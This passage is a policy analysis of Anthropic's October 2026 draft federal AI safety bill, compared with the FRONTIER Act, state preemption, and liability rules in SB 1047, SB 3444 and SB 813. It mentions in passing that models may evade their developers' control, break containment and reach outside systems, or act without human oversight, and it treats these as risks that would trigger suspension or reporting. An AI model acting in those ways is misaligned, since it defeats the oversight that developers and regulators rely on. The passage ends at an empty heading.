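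Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October in a post that thezvi reproduces. He said that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He promised to rewrite the preemption text and said he was open to discussing the blocking rule and the size of the harm that triggers it. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

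### How the blocking rule works

Baker Botts describes the bill's coverage by reference to the June framework. On that basis it would apply only to developers above the framework's thresholds for training compute and for either AI revenue or research spending. For those companies, the process would run as follows:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the findings.
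2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
3. The department decides whether the danger is serious enough. The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
4. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
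5. The department asks a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Business Today notes that officials could not shut it down themselves, even if they were sure of the danger.
6. No other federal department, agency or official may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Calvin found further hurdles in the text. The head of the agency would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's expertise. The bill would also require the judge to consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use.

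The process could still be quick, because Mowshowitz points to a clause that would let the department obtain a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order, without first notifying the developer. He worries about the evidence the department would bring, since its only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator chosen by the developer.

#### Two invented models

Suppose a model can take over a chemical plant's control software, and evaluators expect someone to use it within days in an attack that would seriously injure 30 people and cause $200 million in damage. The danger is imminent and comes from a cyberattack, but the expected harm is below both limits, so the department could not ask a judge to stop the model.

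The answer might change if the 30 injuries were an average. A model with a one-in-ten chance of injuring 300 people also averages 30 injuries, but it poses some risk of injuring more than 50. A judge would then have to decide whether a 10 per cent chance was enough.

A second model finds flaws in payment systems. Evaluators are confident that criminals will use it in cyberattacks causing $2 billion in damage, but can't tell whether the attacks will come next week or in two years. The damage is twice the limit, but the department would have trouble showing that it is imminent. If the criminals used the model for fraud instead, the department's case would fail even if the date were known, because, as Mother Jones points out, fraud is not among the listed risks.

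The limits apply only to the blocking power, so Mother Jones overstates their effect when it concludes that the government could not regulate a model that threatened only a few people. The developer of the chemical-plant model would still have to test it and publish a report on it, and Cimino says the company would remain liable for harm.

The attack on Hugging Face would not have justified a suspension under the rule, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so OpenAI would have had to tell the government about the attack.

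### Compared with the June framework and the FRONTIER Act

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or inadequate reports or evaluations | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people, from three sources | The same figures, also imminent, with more sources |
| Who can stop it | An agency, or a court under one option | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
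| Rulemaking | Review of the coverage criteria at least yearly | Almost none | Binding minimum standards for safety plans within 180 days |
| Evaluators | Official ratings and random assignment suggested | Registered with the department | Licensed for the largest developers, with licences that officials can revoke |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and apparently on suspending models | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

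The draft's most important change from June is the requirement that the danger be imminent. Under the framework, a government could act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. An agency that considered $2 billion in damage a catastrophe could therefore have blocked the payment-systems model without knowing when criminals would use it. The framework also let an agency act because a company had skipped or rushed an evaluation, but the draft's blocking rule, as reported, does not allow suspension for a bad evaluation.

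The draft is broader than the framework in one respect, because it would let a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, whereas the framework's test applied to models as deployed. Cimino presents this as a response to the summer's incidents, and Mowshowitz calls it a big improvement on earlier rules. But the FRONTIER Act, which came nearly three months before the draft, already covers both internal use and development.

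#### Rulemaking

Charlie Bullock of LawAI found that Anthropic's draft contains almost no rulemaking authority, which lets an agency fill in the details of a law with binding regulations, usually after public comment. Without it, a developer has much more freedom to decide how strict its own safety plan should be. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and would review them every year.

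The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking also leaves a gap, because the Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match the capabilities of a model at today's threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and be exempt. The new model would still exceed the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's June framework.

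The act could also exempt a research company from most of its requirements. A developer must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor only if, over three years, it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. SSI, which planned to build only a safe superintelligence, could spend billions without earning that much. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company based on its spending alone.

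#### Emergency shutdown

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, $1 billion and 50 people, and also requires the risk to be "present or impending". So it would not cover the chemical-plant model either, unless an outcome worse than the average was possible. Its list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

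The larger difference is whether a model stays in use while the government makes its case. Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. In the most urgent cases, the Secretary need not give the company a chance to respond first. The Secretary could therefore suspend the payment-systems model while investigating the likely date, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until the department had persuaded a judge.

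A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, which the Secretary's own department conducts and must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the danger continues. Courts can review a final order, but before one is issued they can review a provisional order only if the developer brings a constitutional claim. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

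Calvin and Mowshowitz want stronger powers than Anthropic's draft contains, but even under the FRONTIER Act, the government may intervene too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the act but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

#### Evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could hire only evaluators that the Under Secretary had licensed after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if it approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register but not to get a licence. Bullock expects evaluators would then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He doubts that Anthropic would trust OpenAI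 to choose its own evaluator well.

The framework had already suggested in June that officials address this problem by rating evaluators and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was "still thinking through the options" to stop developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. Bullock thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act because it would employ evaluators on a continuing basis and has better provisions on their access to information. But he thinks the access clause may conflict with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

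The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would also judge safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, has an expected loss of $10 billion and would pass. Pessimists may find this standard alarming, because it might lead a licensed and honest evaluator to approve a model that a more cautious regulator would reject.

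### Preemption

Anthropic's position on state laws has long depended on what Congress would replace them with. Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 partly because it would have left the country with neither state action nor a "national policy as a backstop", as Quartz quotes him. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it preferred federal rules but AI would keep advancing while Washington decided on them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

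In June Anthropic specified that, to meet its condition, the federal law had to be at least as strong as its framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, applied this test to the October draft and concluded that the draft should not override any state law. He found it weaker than the framework, and weaker than some existing state laws on internal use, incident-reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered.

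Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would replace state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. Anthropic has supported all three, so either bill would override state laws that it backed.

The FRONTIER Act also appears to rule out state licensing of frontier models for catastrophic risk. It would override any state requirement that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model. California could not adopt the pessimists' third measure on its own, even if Congress never acted on it. The override has no end date, whereas the Great American AI Act's broader ban on state rules about how developers build models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed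 it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). State attorneys general would keep some influence, because they could choose to receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act. He says the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. This could matter soon because eight states have sued OpenAI and asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If the court agreed, the clause Calvin describes might prevent the states from enforcing the order.

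Cimino accepted part of the criticism. He said the new text would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that ambiguous wording in the draft already favoured the states, and that they could still protect children and whistleblowers. He defended some preemption on practical grounds, because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

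### Two explanations of the draft

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic traded away enforcement and state laws for a weak federal regime because it fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. The comparison with June supports the claim that Anthropic made this trade. The draft is too weak to justify preemption by Anthropic's own test, and the company circulated it after the Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for enforcement. But Mowshowitz is inferring the motive, and Cimino's account that the draft was a translation made at policymakers' request is also possible. Haste might explain a detail missing from such a translation, but the draft's requirement of imminence is a deliberate choice.

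Anthropic can fairly reply that it went further than its rivals. Its draft bill would give officials the power to block a model, which OpenAI's June proposal expressly denied them. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done. Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts AI safety bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

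The company also had reason to fear arbitrary orders. Within five months the Trump administration had designated it a supply chain risk and then forced it to withdraw its best models. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, before any court could review it on ordinary grounds. Bullock calls the draft weaker than the act but concedes that the rulemaking and shutdown powers are the ones a hostile president could most easily abuse. LawAI, in a commentary on the Great American AI Act, likewise took the June suspension as proof that the country needed a transparent and lawful process.

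It is less clear that the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June. The government suspended the models with an export control directive, and Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. His statement is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars other agencies from suspending a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is more explicit, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. So although the act would give the Secretary more power, it might protect developers better against improvised orders.

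Fear of the executive branch explains why Anthropic wants a judge involved. A company could reasonably fear a hostile state official too, and the suit against OpenAI shows that states are willing to seek drastic court orders. But this fear does not explain why Anthropic left the framework's safeguards against lenient evaluators out of the draft. Officials could use licensing to pressure developers, but randomly assigning evaluators would protect the public without giving an official much power over any one developer.

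Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree most about whether it is worse to block a safe model or to leave a dangerous one in use. Cimino compares the blocking rule to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and wants courts to apply a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He wants officials to take the model down first and the company to challenge the order quickly in court. A law could require a judge to review such an order within days, which would reduce the harm from a wrongful suspension while keeping a dangerous model out of use.

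### Lobbying and the politics of a compromise

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The total does not show how much went towards stricter rules, preemption or unrelated business. The company also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favour data-centre construction. This is ordinary commercial lobbying, which makes the increase in spending weak evidence that Anthropic is lobbying for restrictions on itself.

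Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needed to offer a compromise. He points out that Meta put $65 million into its midterm political campaign on AI and then took back $25 million, which he sees as evidence that opponents of regulation are losing strength. He also expects control of at least the House to change hands, so he thinks it would be a mistake to accept preemption from the outgoing Congress after the election.

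Legislators were in more of a hurry. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought that leaders might combine it with other AI bills for a House vote in December. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only a separate Senate bill, by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, had a chance before 2027. A company that wanted to influence the outcome therefore had reason to circulate its text in the autumn, even if waiting might have produced a stronger law.

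Amodei's November essay went further than the draft on enforcement. Cimino had said that Anthropic was exploring how the government could adjust the industry's pace, and the essay proposed a legal waiting period and a government power over training. It also called for government agencies or licensed outsiders to run the tests, while the draft had asked only for registered evaluators. It is unclear whether the essay changed Anthropic's position on preemption. Bullock praised the essay but still said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was a draft that would have preempted some state laws.

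Under the condition Anthropic set in June, a law as strong as Amodei's November principles would better justify overriding state laws than the October draft did. Pessimists would still want to know whether states could go further than Congress, for example by requiring a licence before training. That should become clear if Anthropic publishes its new preemption text.

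## Liability for harm: strict, fault-based or limited

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Liability law determines who pays if a model does cause harm. It can also prevent harm, because developers that expect to pay for damage have a reason to avoid causing it. The strength of that incentive depends on which failures they are liable for and whether they can afford to pay.

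### One accident under three rules

Suppose a model acting without human supervision breaks into the control systems of several power companies and destroys $1 billion of equipment. Its developer had tested the model thoroughly, taken every reasonable precaution and obeyed every law.

Under strict liability, the developer pays the $1 billion even though it was careful. Under fault-based liability, the power companies and their insurers bear the loss because they can't show that the developer was careless. A safe harbour protects a developer that has met stated requirements, such as publishing and following a safety plan. The power companies bear the loss under that rule too, and a court may never examine how careful the developer was.

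Fault-based liability and a safe harbour give different results when a developer is careless in a way that the stated requirements don't cover. If its engineers skipped an obvious test that no law required, and harm resulted, the developer could be liable under a fault-based rule, but a safe harbour would protect it as long as it had met the stated requirements.

| Rule | Who pays if the developer was careful | Who pays if it was careless but met the stated requirements |
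|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer | The developer |
| Fault-based liability | The power companies | The developer |
| Safe harbour | The power companies | The power companies |

American law mostly bases liability on fault. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI audits. Courts impose strict liability, which doesn't require fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Strict liability for frontier AI would add to those exceptions, while a safe harbour would take away a claim that victims already have.

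### Why pessimists want strict liability

Courts applying a fault rule usually examine a developer's precautions and seldom ask whether it should have released the model at all. Suppose a careful release still has a 2 per cent chance of causing the $1 billion loss, an expected harm of $20 million, and the developer expects to earn $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million on average by releasing the model, so it has a reason to hold it back. Under a fault rule, it keeps the $15 million and other people bear the risk. Pessimists believe that even the best precautions now available are inadequate, so a fault rule would not hold developers liable for the harm pessimists fear most.

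Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory whose records they have never seen. But it can't make a company pay more than it has. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed treating the training and deployment of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, and having courts add punitive damages when a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe too large for any developer or insurer to cover. He has helped state legislators in Rhode Island and New York with bills to increase AI developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

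A hypothetical example shows why near misses matter. A company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. It has no financial reason to prevent the other $9.5 billion of expected harm. Now suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100 million accident. If the company expected a court to add $95 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, its expected loss would rise by the missing $9.5 billion, giving it a financial reason to fix the flaw before a catastrophe.

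The main objection to the proposal is the size of that award, because $95 billion is 950 times the actual damage. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage would be $900 million, only about 1 per cent of the $95 billion. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $9.5 billion, a tenth as large. There is no accepted method for telling the two cases apart.

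A legislature could avoid the limit on punitive damages by charging developers a fee before release, but officials would still need the same estimate. The Future of Life Institute's model bill imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe and does not cover near misses.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious test of what developers would accept. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered a company's version of someone else's model if the company had spent at least $10 million on it. The bill addressed "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

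#### The duty of care

The final bill based liability on fault. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. They also had to write a safety and security plan, follow it and publish a redacted version. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that, to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the plan and whether the developer had followed it. The careful developer in the power-company example would therefore have paid nothing.

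The state's Attorney General could have sought a fine from a careless developer, as well as compensation for the damage and punitive damages. The fine could have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for later violations, according to the National Law Review. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, those limits are $20 million and $60 million, far less than the compensation for $1 billion of damage.

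#### The power to sue before harm

Under the July 2024 version of the bill, the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its safety plan fell below the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. Amendments in August removed much of this power, but the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred.

That left California with broad power to block models through the courts. The state could have sought an injunction to enforce the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without waiting until the danger was imminent. Anthropic's October 2026 draft would require the Commerce Department to wait until that point.

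#### Anthropic's request in July

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It mainly asked them to move from enforcement before harm to what it called deterrence. The state would stop deciding which precautions developers should take and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

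The letter argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A new state agency that had never built frontier models might require the wrong things. Deterrence would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew the technology best. The letter added that deterrence should appeal even to developers who doubted the risks, because they could skip the precautions at their own peril.

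Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, even if someone else used the model to cause it. In its letter, Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is not responsible when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

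This was a real concession from a company that sells models to millions of people, since developers could otherwise argue that only the terrorist was to blame. But "best practices" is a weak standard in an industry with about five leading companies, because if none of them had adopted an obvious safeguard, a developer could argue that its plan met best practices without it.

Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm in three situations: when a developer failed to write, publish or implement a plan, when a statement about a plan was false, and when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The imminence requirement in its 2026 draft bill, which Calvin and others criticised, therefore dates back at least to this letter.

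#### The amendments

The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. Wiener said the changes took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic said the new text was halfway between its own version and the original. The table compares some of its requests with the results it described to the governor.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August amendments did |
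|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing state agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm to three situations | Narrowed it substantially, but kept injunctions for the whole bill |
| Treat the safety plan as evidence of reasonable care | Connected a developer's liability to the quality of its plan |
| Drop the duty on cloud providers to identify large customers | No change |
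| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No change |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | No change |

The final bill also created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. The California State Assembly later described the board as a new state agency, and Anthropic had asked for no new agencies. A year after this bill, SB 53 set the reporting deadline Anthropic had requested.

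#### Anthropic's conclusion in August

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. In the letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but said that companies like itself could manage the burden of complying. It counted clearer liability among the main benefits because this would give developers a reason to write safety plans that actually prevented catastrophes.

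Anthropic still worried most about enforcement before any harm had occurred. It called the injunction power "a vector for overreach" and feared that ambiguous rules for auditors could draw audits away from safety. Even so, it thought a bill with both was probably worth having.

In the letter, Anthropic also argued that any law on frontier AI should require transparency, but that transparency was not enough, since a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. It wanted "harder incentives" too, and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or rules on insurance. It thought detailed government requirements might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

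#### OpenAI, Google and Musk

OpenAI was among the bill's firmest opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google also opposed the bill. Musk, whose company xAI the bill would also have covered, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it.

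In its August letter, Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory be for Congress to address, but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

#### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. That is a good argument against relying on liability alone, since courts usually award damages only after someone has been harmed.

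Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped liability and, he said, focused on transparency instead (Fortune, 2025). When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This criticism does not fit well with Anthropic's August 2024 letter, which praised the amended SB 1047 for requiring companies to have safety plans "whose details are up to them". The criticism describes the original SB 1047 better than the amended version that Newsom vetoed.

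### Whether Anthropic strengthened or weakened liability

In 2024, Anthropic supported more liability than existing law imposed, but less regulation than the bill it sought to amend. It accepted that a developer might have to pay for a disaster somebody else caused with its model, and it wanted this written into law. It did not ask for a cap on damages or protection for developers that followed the rules. On liability for catastrophes, its amendments would have left victims better off than having no bill.

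However, Anthropic offered this liability as a replacement for most of the state's power to act before harm occurs, and it is a poor replacement for the worst disasters because the incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $50 billion loses the same amount whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion, and after an extinction nobody is left to sue. The August letter calls catastrophic risks the most serious and the least likely to be handled well by the market.

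Liability also does little to deter people who sincerely think the risk is tiny. A chief executive who puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in a million sees an expected cost of $1 million, however harsh the liability rule is. Anthropic presented developers' freedom to ignore risks they don't believe in as an advantage of its plan, but the public would share the consequences if those developers were wrong.

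In Anthropic's defence, safety testing was immature in mid-2024, and Anthropic kept an exception for imminent danger. Its forecast that stricter rules might suit the industry in two or three years was sincere, or at least consistent with its later positions. In June 2026, less than two years later, it proposed giving governments the power to block models, and in November Amodei rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety.

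### Illinois's SB 3444

In 2026 the debate shifted from adding liability to removing it. In February, Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety plan before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report.

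A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that does something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The power-company example meets this definition, so a developer that skipped an obvious test would owe nothing if it was merely careless.

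The threshold means a developer could owe less for causing more harm. If the same careless developer's model had destroyed $900 million of equipment, the harm would be too small for the shield, and the developer could owe the full amount under ordinary liability. Destroying another $100 million of equipment would reduce that liability to zero.

A developer that had written a similar safety plan could also meet the conditions by accepting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had asked California for the same two alternatives in 2025, but for compliance with the state's AI rules rather than for immunity.

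Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. The bill would have required proof of intention or recklessness, which would have set a very low standard for companies to meet. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

#### Who supported it

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. Anthropic opposed the bill the same month. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported a rival bill that required safety plans and incident reports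 and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

OpenAI changed its position within weeks. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI said in written testimony in May that the company did not support the safe harbour (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It’s just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonise state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company’s silence on liability for an endorsement.

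Her explanation is difficult to accept, because a company could hardly support this bill for its safety rules while having no view on its liability shield. The shield is the core of the bill. The safety plan and the transparency report appear in the text only as conditions for immunity, so without the immunity a developer that published neither would not break any rule. Almost the only separate duty is to be truthful when certifying an agreement with a federal agency.

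Public opinion may explain the retreat. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which wants stronger safety laws, said the group's poll found that 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a later version of the rival bill that requires independent audits. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

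### California's SB 813

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, originally included a safe harbour that was removed in stages. Under the March 2025 version, private organisations chosen by the Attorney General would certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could use the certificate to defeat the claim, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the nonprofit sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

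The Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis that immunity relieves companies of the responsibility to act carefully and forces injured people to bear losses they did not cause. By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Courts would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have protected developers much less than immunity.

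The final text also dropped the presumption. Under that text, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer underwent an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. In the power-company case, the developer could show the jury the audit as evidence of care, and the power companies could reply that the auditors had missed an obvious test.

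The audits are voluntary, but the law may still pressure developers to have them. BSA, a software industry association, complained in August that the bill could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". A developer that declined one might have to explain why to a jury. That pressure depends on the standards, and the state agency has until January 2028 to set up the system.

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 in September 2026, after the immunity and the presumption were removed from the bill. This is modest evidence that the company no longer requires protection from lawsuits before supporting a safety law.

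### Liability in Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would override some state safety laws, but Cimino said, in the post that thezvi reproduces, that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". The power companies could therefore still sue a careless developer under state law, even if the government had never had grounds to stop its model.

Cimino's assurance about common law, the law that judges make through their decisions, does not clearly extend to the new statutes that pessimists want. If a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a developer might argue that the federal law overrode it. A judge's ruling that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous under common law would be less open to that argument. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty in its promised rewrite by protecting state liability statutes as well.

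### Amodei's position in November 2026

Amodei's November essay, in a passage that thezvi quotes, takes a clear position on liability:

- AI regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing tort liability, the body of law that lets injured people sue for compensation.
- Companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility apportioned according to fault.
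- "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability."

He adds that liability is not enough to ensure safety, and he wants regulation as well as existing product liability rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He thinks liability is vital, but that the incentives it creates are not aligned well enough to ensure safety on their own.

Amodei thus rejects the safe harbours in SB 3444 and the first version of SB 813, but he does not accept strict liability either. In the power-company example, the developer that skipped an obvious test would pay even though it had obeyed every rule, while the careful developer would not. Dividing responsibility by fault also differs from the Future of Life Institute's model bill, under which every developer that contributed to a model owes the full amount at first. If two developers were equally to blame for $1 billion of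 damage and one went bankrupt, the victims could recover the full $1 billion from the other under the model bill, but only $500 million if each developer owed just its own share.

Keeping existing liability law is in some tension with insisting on fault, because existing law is not entirely based on fault. American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless. An Illinois bill, SB 2502, would define AI as a product, and Cutinello reports that the Software and Information Industry Association opposed it. Bethany Abbate, the association's director of AI policy, said that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. If courts began to treat frontier models as defective products, Amodei's wish to leave existing law alone would conflict with his wish for a fault standard.

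Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, but he does not list the exceptions. If liability is not one of them, a state could adopt strict liability even though he has not recommended it.

### Whether any developer has endorsed strict liability

Anthropic does not endorse strict liability in its two letters on SB 1047, nor does OpenAI in its Illinois testimony as Miller quotes it, nor Amodei in his November passage. These are a few statements by two companies about particular bills, not the result of a systematic search of developers' speeches, consultation responses and lobbying records, so someone at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or SSI may have supported strict liability elsewhere.

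Anthropic came closest to endorsing strict liability in August 2024, when it named "strengthening liability for catastrophes" as one possible way to make safety plans effective. That phrase could describe either strict liability or the fault-based rule Anthropic had proposed a month earlier. Amodei's insistence on reasonable care in 2026 suggests the company meant the latter.

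## Whether responsible scaling policies were offered in place of binding rules

Several of the bills on safety and liability depend on a safety plan that the developer writes for itself. Developers were publishing such plans before lawmakers asked for them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP is a company's own rule that it will hold back more capable models until it has safeguards to match. Pessimists soon suspected that companies were offering these policies to keep governments from imposing a halt or strict rules. The people who designed and defended RSPs wrote a good deal about their intentions in the autumn of 2023.

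### How an RSP works

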